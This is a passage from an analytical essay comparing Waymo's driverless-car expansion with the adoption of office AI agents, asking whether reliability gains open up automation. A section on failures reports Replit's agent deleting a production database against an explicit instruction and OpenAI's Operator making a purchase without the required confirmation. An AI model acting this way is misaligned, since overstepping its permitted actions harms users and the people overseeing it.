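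Karpathy's two or three nines in five years works out to one every 20 to 30 months, close to the two years per nine that METR's original trend would imply. At that pace, going from the one nine of a demonstration to the ten nines that alyssavance estimated for human drivers would take 15 to 23 years. The comparison is rough, because Karpathy doesn't say whether he is measuring reliability per drive, per mile or per decision.

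If there are many separate kinds of failure, it isn't clear why each nine should take the same amount of work. Suppose the second most common kind is a quarter as frequent as the first, the third is a ninth as frequent as the first, and so on. Fixing the ten most common kinds would leave about 6% of failures, but reaching 0.6% would require fixing a hundred kinds, and reaching 0.06% would require fixing a thousand. The work per nine stays constant only if developers get much faster at finding and fixing failures, or if one change fixes many kinds at once.

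Larger fleets make rare failures easier to find. In 2016, the developer with the most autonomous driving had covered about 1.3 million miles, according to GlobalSpec, so it would have met a situation that comes up once in a million miles about once. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, now drives 50 million miles every quarter. Its cars would meet the same situation about 50 times in that period.

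### From demonstrations to paid rides

Karpathy dates the first demonstrations to the 1980s, when Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads. Google started its self-driving programme, which later became Waymo, in January 2009, according to Wikipedia. Around 2014, a friend who worked there took Karpathy for a drive around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and Karpathy thought the technology was very close.

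Inverse's *Google, Tesla Rack Up the Miles* reported forecasts from 2016 that put driverless cars four, seven or ten years away. The four-year forecast came true only in part of Phoenix, where Waymo opened a driverless ride-hailing service in 2020. Figures from Hawkins, who covers transport for The Verge, imply that the service covered about 45 square miles. In 2023, Waymo was expanding it to 180 square miles and also had a service in San Francisco. Karpathy's standard for success is that people no longer need a driving licence, and by that standard even the ten-year forecast has failed.

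Early services also got in the way of other traffic. According to Fortune (2023), San Francisco officials counted 92 incidents involving cars from Cruise, a rival to Waymo, in the second half of 2022, and asked the state to slow the companies' expansion.

Later plans were also too optimistic, but less so. In late 2025, Waymo planned to expand to 20 more cities in 2026, including London and Tokyo (eWeek, *Waymo Accelerates*, 2025). By mid-September 2026, it had opened in ten new cities, all in the United States.

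### Why rare failures are hard to measure

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves. The simplest case is a car that has never had the kind of accident in question. To be 95% confident that its true accident rate is below r per mile, it must have driven

m = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

miles without one. Matching American drivers' one fatal accident per 100 million miles therefore takes about 300 million miles with none at all.

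Showing a small improvement takes far longer. If the cars had 20% fewer fatal accidents than people, they would have to drive over 5 billion miles to show that they were safer, because a few chance accidents could hide the difference. Waymo would need more than 25 years to drive that far at its present rate. A large improvement would be much easier to show, since cars with 95% fewer fatal accidents would have an 86% chance of driving their first 300 million miles without one.

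Kalra and Paddock concluded that proving reliability could take hundreds of millions or even hundreds of billions of miles of driving. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far, so test drives alone could not show that the cars were safe before companies released them. Paddock said in Automotive Fleet that even 10 million miles would not have been enough to draw statistical conclusions.

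The more common a type of accident is, the fewer miles of driving it takes to measure its rate. In a 2016 exchange between safety engineers, one concluded from the RAND graph that a million miles would be enough to compare ordinary crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this holds only if the driverless cars face the same range of conditions as human drivers, equally often. A million miles in sunny Phoenix would therefore be little evidence of how safe the cars are in Denver in January.

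*Driving to Safety* also assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, considers it more realistic to ask how much the miles add to the confidence engineers already have from designing and testing the car. Even then, strong claims are hard to prove, and changes to the car or its use complicate them further.

The moment a system crosses a reliability threshold is hard to detect, because for years a system slightly better than people looks almost the same as one slightly worse. Even if all driverless cars had passed the human level on the same day, nobody could have known it at the time. Regulators and companies would have had to wait for the evidence or act without it.

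### Where driverless cars stand in late 2026

Waymo serves 15 American cities. News reports give different totals, mainly because the company was opening in new cities as the reports were published. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gave a total of 14 on 2 September, after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened. Las Vegas became the fifteenth on 14 September, according to *Waymo débarque à Las Vegas avec ses taxis sans conducteur* (Loupia, 2026). *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026) gives a total of 16, which doesn't fit the same blogger's count of 13 two weeks earlier.

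Small (2026) reports in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* that Waymo had nearly 4,000 cars in August. Most are in its older markets. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates of over 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix, but only about 100 in Dallas and a few dozen in Denver.

In California, which publishes detailed figures, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That was only 8% above the previous peak in April.

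Waymo has a good safety record. Waymo (2026) compared its 270 million driverless miles through June with benchmarks for human drivers in the same places. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The 82% figure implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. In December 2025, when Waymo had driven about 100 million miles, it put the reduction in serious crashes at 91%, according to WSJ's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). Its advantage has therefore held up as the fleet has grown.

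This is Waymo's own analysis, and it covers only the five oldest markets. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found a lower crash rate. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception. If the same software does worse there than elsewhere, that supports the domain-by-domain view.

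Tesla's reliability is harder to judge. Its robotaxi area in Houston covered about 250 square miles in late October, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). Loupia reports that Nevada has also cleared Tesla and Uber to deploy several thousand more robotaxis between them. But the size of a service area and a permit to deploy don't show how reliable the cars are.

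Karpathy considers Tesla's approach more scalable than Waymo's, which relies on many sensors, though he isn't neutral because he led Tesla's work. If Tesla's cars could soon drive anywhere without preparation, that would be strong evidence for a general threshold. So far, Tesla, like Waymo, runs its robotaxis within fixed boundaries, one market at a time.

### Failures and fixes

Some failures have simple fixes. Waymo's cars used to wait behind stopped delivery trucks because going around them meant crossing a double line. They now pass the truck as a person would, as part of Waymo's effort to make them more "confidently assertive". That effort may have had side effects. The same WSJ article mentions a car that apparently slowed at a junction where it should have stopped completely.

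School buses have been more difficult. American drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign. After its cars broke this rule, Waymo issued software recalls, which are formal safety fixes delivered as updates. But Austin's school district then recorded further violations, according to a Reuters report cited by CarPro. The first fixes weren't enough, even though the rule is simple and the company knew what was going wrong.

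In December 2025, a power cut hit 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put traffic lights out. Some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and the company had to suspend its service (Fortune, 2025). Human drivers also make mistakes at dark traffic lights, but they don't all make the same one. When every car runs the same software, one weakness can make many of them fail at once and block streets across a city.

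Something similar happened on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. Waymo's cars blocked intersections as the crowd tried to leave, and some people were stuck for over three hours. At least two cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one caught fire, according to Small.

The power cut and the fireworks may have exposed two separate weaknesses that each need their own fix, or they may both show that the cars cope badly when normal traffic breaks down. A general fix is more plausible if the weakness is shared. But Waymo had more than six months between the two events, and whatever it changed after the first didn't prevent the second.

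New problems have also appeared elsewhere. BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) reports that cars circled dangerously fast in Atlanta, blocked bike lanes in Denver and entered closed construction zones on freeways. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a New York Times story republished by The Star, describes cars that keep encountering situations they aren't prepared to handle. The domain-by-domain view predicts such problems. But driving more miles in the old cities would also expose the cars to more rare events, so an increase in glitches doesn't prove that new cities cause them.

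Old problems can return too. Hawkins reports that emergency officials from San Francisco and Austin told federal regulators that Waymo was "backsliding", with cars freezing in front of fire stations and committing more traffic violations. Yet in the third quarter of 2026 Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles in California, its lowest rate in seven quarters. (California counts any contact, however minor, which helps explain why this figure is much higher than the insurers' 1.28.) Both accounts can be true, because Waymo's cars can get better at avoiding crashes while still getting in the way.

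When Waymo fixes a problem, it can send the fix to all its cars. Waymo (2023) compares its software updates to a driving lesson for one car that teaches the whole fleet. Even if a failure is local, a repair made after an incident in Austin also protects people in Tampa. Developers don't have to start again in each city, which a strict domain-by-domain view leaves out.

### The people behind the cars

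Karpathy told Patel that an empty driver's seat is a little deceptive. He said companies have remote staff who help the cars, so in some sense they have only moved the driver "to somewhere where you can't see them". He also said he knew nothing about the specifics at Waymo.

Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote team helped a car during 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter. That is about four stops for every 100 rides, or one every 200 miles, and about 73 an hour across the state. As a rough estimate, even if each took five minutes, six people could handle the average load for a fleet of over 2,000 cars. Waymo must need more staff than that, because requests come in bursts, but far fewer than one per car. So Waymo has removed most of the driving labour, although cleaning, charging and repairs still need people.

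These figures also show that the number of nines depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Waymo's cars cover about 99.5% of miles without a remote-assistance stop, which is a little over two nines, and about 99.9994% without a collision, which is over five. For every collision in the quarter, there were about 800 remote-assistance stops. Driverless taxis became possible long before the cars could handle everything alone, because a car that can't handle a situation can usually stop and wait for help.

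The collision rate fell between the second and third quarters, but the rate of remote help didn't. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, though the difference suggests that vehicles can become safer without needing less remote help.

Remote assistance works worst when many cars need it at once, as they might in a power cut, or when somebody can't wait. According to AI Directory, Austin officials said that a driverless car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes, and that reaching Waymo's support staff sometimes took longer than before. California planned rules for July 2026 that would give companies 30 seconds to answer emergency workers' calls and let officials order driverless cars to leave an area within two minutes.

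An office agent could use the same arrangement if it recognised when it was stuck, but Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents are poor at this. A stopped car is also easy to notice, and cameras show its surroundings, but a person who takes over a half-finished tax return may have to read the whole file.

### How quickly does the system enter a new city?

The best evidence for a threshold is the pace of Waymo's expansion.

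| Public driverless rides began | New cities | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Phoenix | 1 |
| 2024 | San Francisco, Los Angeles | 3 |
| 2025 | Austin, Atlanta | 5 |
| January to August 2026 | Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando, Nashville | 11 |
| September 2026 | Denver, San Diego, Tampa, Las Vegas | 15 |

Waymo opened its first city 11 years after Google's programme began and its second about four years later, although some people could already ride in San Francisco before 2024. In 2026, it opened a new city every four weeks on average. Four of them opened together early in the year, which *The Robots Are Driving Now. And It's Getting Real* (tobygeeksout, 2026) describes as a first for the company. This pattern of years of little change followed by rapid spread resembles the threshold claim on a small scale.

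However, Waymo prepares several cities at once, so the gap between launches doesn't show how long each one takes. Waymo first maps each city and drives its cars there with a specialist on board. It then removes the specialist and lets only employees ride (Waymo, 2026), and finally opens rides to the public. On 8 July, Waymo said it would soon remove the specialists in its four newest cities (Holt, 2026). Public rides began 55 days later in three of them and 68 days later in Las Vegas. The last stages therefore took about two months at most, not counting the earlier mapping and supervised driving.

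The next stage, in which Waymo usually takes riders from a waiting list before opening to everyone, has also become shorter in some places. It lasted from February to 4 August in Dallas, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). It took about eight months in San Antonio, but only six weeks in San Diego and Tampa.

Waymo now has more cars, and regulators have become more familiar with them, so better driving may not be the only reason for the faster pace. *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) reports that San Diego got its final approval in August, shortly before the launch. The cars may therefore have been ready earlier. The number of cities measures how widely Waymo operates, not how well its cars drive, which METR's time horizon for self-driving is meant to measure.

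Waymo also chose which cities to enter. Nearly all of the 15 have mild winters, and only Denver has a long snowy season. The rapid spread through Texas and Florida shows that the software handles new streets well, but not that it would handle a Minneapolis winter equally well. Each launch also covers only part of a driver's job. The Las Vegas service began with 24 square miles, and in Dallas Waymo tests freeways and the airport separately before it offers them to riders. In 2026 the company suspended freeway driving for more than two months, while its cars kept driving on other roads.

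So even driving didn't become automatable all at once. A general system made each new city much easier to add, but Waymo still had to test for particular roads and conditions. The evidence fits best with a view between a single threshold and a fresh start in every setting, where most of the skill carries over and the rest takes weeks or months of local work.

### Was better than human enough?

Driving is also a test of whether matching human reliability is enough to automate a job. Waymo has reported a far lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers since at least 2025, but the 200 million miles its cars drive each year are less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive.

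Hardware explains part of this. Every additional automated driver needs its own car and somewhere to charge and maintain it. Axios reports that Waymo's cars adapt quickly to new markets but that charging and maintenance could limit growth. Law is another obstacle, since New York and Washington, D.C. still require a human operator behind the wheel.

The cars must also earn enough, and a car that drives better than a person can still lose money. Karpathy said in 2025 that Waymo had few cars because they weren't economical. Its fleet has grown since, but in the third quarter of 2026 its cars drove nearly 48% of their California miles without a passenger, up from 41% the quarter before. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, or that Waymo was moving cars into new areas.

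### Does the comparison hold for office work?

Several of these obstacles are weaker in an office. Patel pointed out to Karpathy that running another copy of a language model costs much less than building another car. Karpathy agreed that software is "a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". An AI company with a reliable bookkeeping agent could offer it in every city on the same day.

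A car also has to react within a fraction of a second, which limits how large a model it can use, while an office agent can spend ten minutes on an invoice. Stopping is less risky for the agent too, since a stopped car can block an ambulance. Many office errors are reversible and few are fatal, so the break-even error rate is much higher for a refund than for a left turn across traffic.

But Karpathy doesn't accept that software can always tolerate more failures. A mistake in production code could leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. Patel added that human drivers make a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and that an agent would do the equivalent amount of work far sooner. For example, a hundred copies working at ten times human speed do seven years' work in two and a half days, so an error rate that looks excellent for one person could mean a serious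 failure every week.

Failures are also easier to notice on the road than in office work. A crash leaves damage and a blocked street brings complaints, and Waymo learns from these what to fix. Bad reasoning in a report may go unnoticed for years. Developers of office agents could therefore take longer than Waymo to find rare failures, even if their agents do far more work than Waymo's cars.

Patel suggested, more optimistically, that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which AI models now have before anyone trains them for a particular job. Using a current model in a new field might then be like taking a driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't fully convinced, because language models still have many gaps and it isn't clear how much they can do without training for the job.

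Patel's comparison is weakest where it treats a new occupation like a new city. Las Vegas has different streets from Phoenix, but a taxi there has the same goal, controls and sensors, and nearly the same traffic rules. The equivalent for an accounting agent is moving to another accounting firm. Moving from accountancy to nursing or sales changes the job itself, which Waymo's expansion never did. As Karpathy said, driving is only one of thousands of things that people do. Driving's record is good evidence that an agent that works in one firm could soon work in many similar ones, but almost no evidence that different occupations would become automatable together.

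## What have organisations found when they put agents to work?

Offices have been using agents for much less time than cities have had driverless cars. Nearly all the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it comes from companies that sell agents. It is still relevant to whether unreliability is what holds automation back, and whether an organisation that overcomes it in one workflow also overcomes it in others.

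### Ten steps at a time

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilots, which spanned 26 fields, including banking, health care and retail.

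In 68% of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Frequent intervention makes sense under the compounding formula, because an agent that gets 99% of steps right will usually complete ten steps without an error but will usually make at least one error in 100 steps. If a person checks the work after every ten steps and fixes any errors, a 100-step job needs about one fix on average.

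When asked about their top priority in development, 38% of practitioners chose "core technical performance", 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main bottleneck. This supports the first premise of the threshold claim, but less firmly than it seems to, because the top category also includes robustness and scalability, and most respondents chose something else.

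The interviews show a similar mixture. Seven of the 20 teams lacked good enough tests and had to rely on expert reviewers, five found that errors grew as tasks became more complex, and five had trouble connecting agents to old systems without breaking security or compliance rules. Pan and colleagues count all three as reliability problems, though the last is really about integration. The sample also leaves out organisations that decided against using agents, including any whose lawyers vetoed them.

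The teams got these agents into production despite their reliability problems mostly by restricting what the agents could do. Sixteen of the 20 used fixed workflows. One agent that seeks insurers' approval for medical treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. Another diagnoses faults in live computer systems but can only write a report for an engineer. Restrictions like these make errors less harmful or easier to catch, so an agent can be less reliable and still be worth using.

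Teams have to redo much of that work for each new deployment. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no formal benchmark, and the five that built their own found them hard to reuse because the tasks were so specific. One team had to handle different tools and dialogue for every client. Switching to a better model could also break an agent, because developers had tailored its prompts and tests to the old one, so some teams kept the old model running alongside the new. These findings are consistent with the domain-by-domain view, although the teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and today's models may need less tailoring.

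In a smaller study, *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. Seven companies used AI in production mainly as an assistant, four gave agents bounded tasks such as reviewing code, and one had agents that delegated work to each other. People still verified the output at all five companies in the last two groups. The sample leans towards companies with an interest in AI, so the average company was probably further behind.

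One of the 12, a company that works under safety regulations, had built a group of agents that assess the risks of malfunctions. It couldn't rely on them for safety work, which requires documented limits on how a tool behaves. Nobody could tell the company where the agents fail, and a higher success rate wouldn't have been enough without that knowledge.

*READY or Not* (2026) proposes testing an agent on one workflow at a time to find how much human review it needs to reach a required level of reliability, and what the arrangement costs. Two agents had almost the same success rate on their own, but to qualify at a target of 76%, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. Differences like this can arise when one agent's mistakes are easier to spot than the other's. So even within a single workflow, an agent's success rate doesn't determine how much labour it saves.

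### How much freedom do users give agents?

If unreliability is what stops people from delegating, they should delegate more as models improve, and over the long run they have. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that the share of use in which people simply hand Claude a task rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. But Anthropic (2026) measured a slight shift back towards collaborating with Claude in February 2026, just as it released a stronger model.

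Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. New users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, this had risen to more than 40%. They also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, with the rate rising from 5% of turns to 9%. Experienced users had evidently moved from approving every step to watching for problems.

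Agents' longest stretches of uninterrupted work, the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The longest stretches grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, something other than the models' reliability is holding users back. However, people need time to learn how far they can trust a new model, and that delay would smooth out a jump even if reliability were all they cared about.

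Anthropic's own use of Claude Code provides some evidence that reliability matters. Between August and December 2025, the tool's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of times they stepped in during a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Outside Claude Code, Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Nearly half were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. (Claude did the classifying, and agents that take many actions count for more in these figures.)

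Having a person approve an agent's actions doesn't guarantee that dangerous ones are stopped, though. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the actions Claude Code asks about. In the company's test with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, while an automated check stopped 89%. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default on most plans. These figures come from a company promoting its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code. But if the result is roughly right, some work that officially has human oversight is already close to automation.

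People also give the same model more autonomy in some products than in others. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that producing a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of discussion in chat but a single instruction in Claude Code. Part of the gap in autonomy between the two products remained when both ran the same model, so the model's reliability can't explain that part. It may exist because people who want to delegate choose Claude Code.

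OpenAI's data suggest the same. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares three groups' use of Codex, OpenAI's agent, with their use of the ChatGPT chatbot.

| Group | Share of active users who used Codex in a 28-day period | Codex's share of the text generated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with accounts through an organisation | 17.3% | 63.3% |
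| OpenAI's staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

Johnston and colleagues argue that the groups would look similar if adoption depended only on what the models can do. They attribute the differences to access to files and systems, workers' skills, managers' expectations and procedures for review. These factors probably explain part of the differences, but the groups also do different work, and OpenAI's staff can use as much AI as they like. Growth was also uneven within OpenAI, where the output a typical researcher generated with AI grew more than 50-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, compared with 13-fold for a typical employee in a legal role.

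OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* makes a similar comparison between firms. The customers furthest ahead have the same models as everyone else, but they give agents more context and tools and delegate more work to them. OpenAI reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of Codex users asked for something that would take a person over an hour. This doesn't show that those tasks were automated, because the figure doesn't measure how often people could use the result without checking it.

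### Customer service

Customer service should be among the first occupations to be automated. Much of the work is repetitive, it happens by text or phone, companies have records of millions of past conversations, and most mistakes do little harm. If agents had passed a threshold that opened up many occupations to automation, employment in call centres would be falling sharply.

Global call-centre employment is shrinking, but slowly. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts it 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, the first such falls since at least 2009. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move with other office work, but after ChatGPT's launch it stalled or fell while other office employment kept growing. That makes AI a plausible cause,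 though it doesn't rule out others.

In the Philippines, by contrast, contact centres and similar businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* also describes offshore call centres as growing. Revelio Labs found that the decline began in rich countries, so both trends can be real. Companies may be automating some calls and sending others abroad.

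Employment is also a slow and indirect measure of automation. The Straits Times cites research in which AI assistance let support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour. Whether that reduces employment depends on how much extra business any resulting price cuts attract. Companies may also hire less before they dismiss anyone. In American payroll data, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI has lagged behind that of their peers in other jobs, mainly because of weaker hiring.

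Some companies cut staff too early. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in 2025 after introducing a voice bot, then reversed them within weeks and admitted it had misjudged how much work remained.

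These reversals suggest that agents could not take over all of the work, but they don't show that automation failed. Klarna kept its assistant, which had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month, but found that the rest of the work still needed people. In the bank's case, the managers' forecast was as much the problem as the bot's performance.

### A threshold for one kind of prescription

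A regulator could set a reliability threshold for a single narrow task. For example, a state could let an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, on condition that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, physicians would review the decisions after they were made, and from then on they would check a weekly sample.

If the physicians find nothing wrong in the first 100 cases, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. A clean record over 500 patients would lower that limit to about 0.6%. Even a perfect result would therefore establish only a little over two nines of reliability, far short of the three to five that Rabanser and colleagues suggest for high-stakes work.

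A system with 99% reliability may be good enough if it can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. The same record wouldn't justify letting it prescribe heart drugs, where an error could kill someone. Utah lets an AI system renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, but renewing a prescription a doctor already chose is a different task from deciding on a new one. Weekly samples also matter because an update to the model could change how it behaves.

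Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US government, recommends a similar scheme. Organisations would set reliability thresholds before an agent leaves testing, and vary them with the use. A chatbot that handles customers' money would have to be more consistent than a research assistant that only employees see.

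### Three failures and what would have prevented them

The best-known failures of deployed agents had different causes. In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite an explicit instruction not to make changes. OpenAI's Operator bought eggs that a user had only asked it to find, skipping the confirmation that OpenAI's rules required. Rabanser and colleagues also cite a New York City chatbot for local businesses that repeatedly gave illegal advice. When ten journalists asked it the same question in 2024, it gave them different wrong answers.

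Ordinary software could have prevented the first two. A database can require a password that the agent doesn't have before deleting anything, and a payment system can hold a payment until the customer presses a button. These safeguards work in many fields and don't require a better model, but they stop only the actions that someone has thought to block.

New York's chatbot needed the city's rules in a form it could use, and someone who knew those rules well enough to test it. Blocking certain actions wouldn't have helped, because its whole job was to give advice. Voting among its answers wouldn't have helped either, since all ten were wrong. A chatbot for Chicago would need the same preparation and testing with Chicago's rules.

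Such errors can cost companies money as well as goodwill, because companies can't easily disown them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. Princeton University cites the case as establishing that organisations are responsible for what their agents tell people.

### What would a flawless agent still be unable to do?

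To separate unreliability from other obstacles, we can imagine an expert who never makes mistakes but has only the agent's files, permissions and memory. If the expert would also fail, making the agent more reliable won't help.

Missing context is the most common obstacle of this kind. At the companies that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues studied, product knowledge was scattered across code, documents and departments, and some of it concerned in-house programming languages that barely appear in any model's training data. One participant thought it unfair to compare agents with developers, because the agents don't have all the information. Anthropic similarly found that the most common reason people interrupted Claude Code, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. When Claude stopped on its own, 13% of the time it was to clarify a vague request and 12% of the time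 it was because it lacked a password or other access.

Agents also don't learn a job by doing it. Developers at the companies with only assistants had to explain the background and the goal each time they used one. One company built a searchable store of its internal documents for its agents, but it took a lot of work to keep this up to date with changes to the code, most of which a new employee would pick up on the job.

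Integration can even prevent a company from using the most reliable model. Several companies wouldn't let confidential data leave their premises, so they ran smaller models on their own computers and accepted worse results. They wouldn't benefit from a breakthrough in a cloud-only model until the data rules changed or someone released a version they could run themselves.

Some clients may keep wanting to deal with a person even if an agent makes fewer mistakes. Klarna's customers, for example, wanted to be able to reach one. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic asked which tasks AI would never be able to do. The most common answers involved judgement and awareness of context. Respondents, especially those with at least 15 years of experience, also mentioned building trust and managing people. They have an interest in believing this, and "never" may be too strong.

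### Would more dependable agents dissolve the other obstacles?

Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers, offer a general explanation of why obstacles like these cause delays. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Each stage moves at its own pace. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to rebuild them around electric motors instead of just replacing the steam engine. Rabanser and colleagues place reliability at the product stage, before the human and organisational obstacles. On this account, crossing a reliability threshold would remove one obstacle to automation, but those later ones would remain.

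Reliability isn't the only technical barrier either. The report from the UK's AI Security Institute lists it as one of six barriers to human-level AI, and Rabanser and colleagues also mention adaptability and originality. An agent could be perfectly dependable at familiar tasks and still get stuck when a client asks for something new. Rabanser's team has a hunch that measuring the other barriers as closely as they measured reliability would reveal more areas of slow progress.

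Defenders of the threshold claim can reasonably reply that several of these obstacles exist because agents are unreliable. Companies withhold access because an agent might delete something. Managers insist on reviewing all of an agent's work because some of it is wrong, and customers ask for a person because the last chatbot didn't help them. If agents became dependable, people would drop these precautions, and much of what looks like organisational inertia would disappear. An agent that detected when it lacked information and asked for it would also have less trouble with missing context.

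The evidence partly supports this. Pan's teams limited their agents to a few steps to contain errors, so they would presumably loosen the limits if errors became rare. Companies liable for their chatbots' mistakes would also pay less if the chatbots made fewer.

But even a dependable agent can't use a document that nobody has written, or a 30-year-old claims system it isn't connected to. If organisations drop their precautions, they will probably do so one workflow at a time, because a hospital or a bank will want to see a good record on its own cases before it stops checking. For example, a clean record on acne creams would not give an insurer a reason to stop reviewing claims.

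The slow-diffusion account fits established organisations better than new ones. In the 2026 interviews, the only company whose agents delegated to each other also had its data on a single cloud platform and few old systems to work around. OpenAI's staff had moved almost entirely to Codex little more than a year after its release. A new insurer could build its records and procedures around agents from the start and handle claims with far fewer people than an older rival using the same model. If it undercut that rival on price, the older firm might have to reorganise much faster than factory owners once did.
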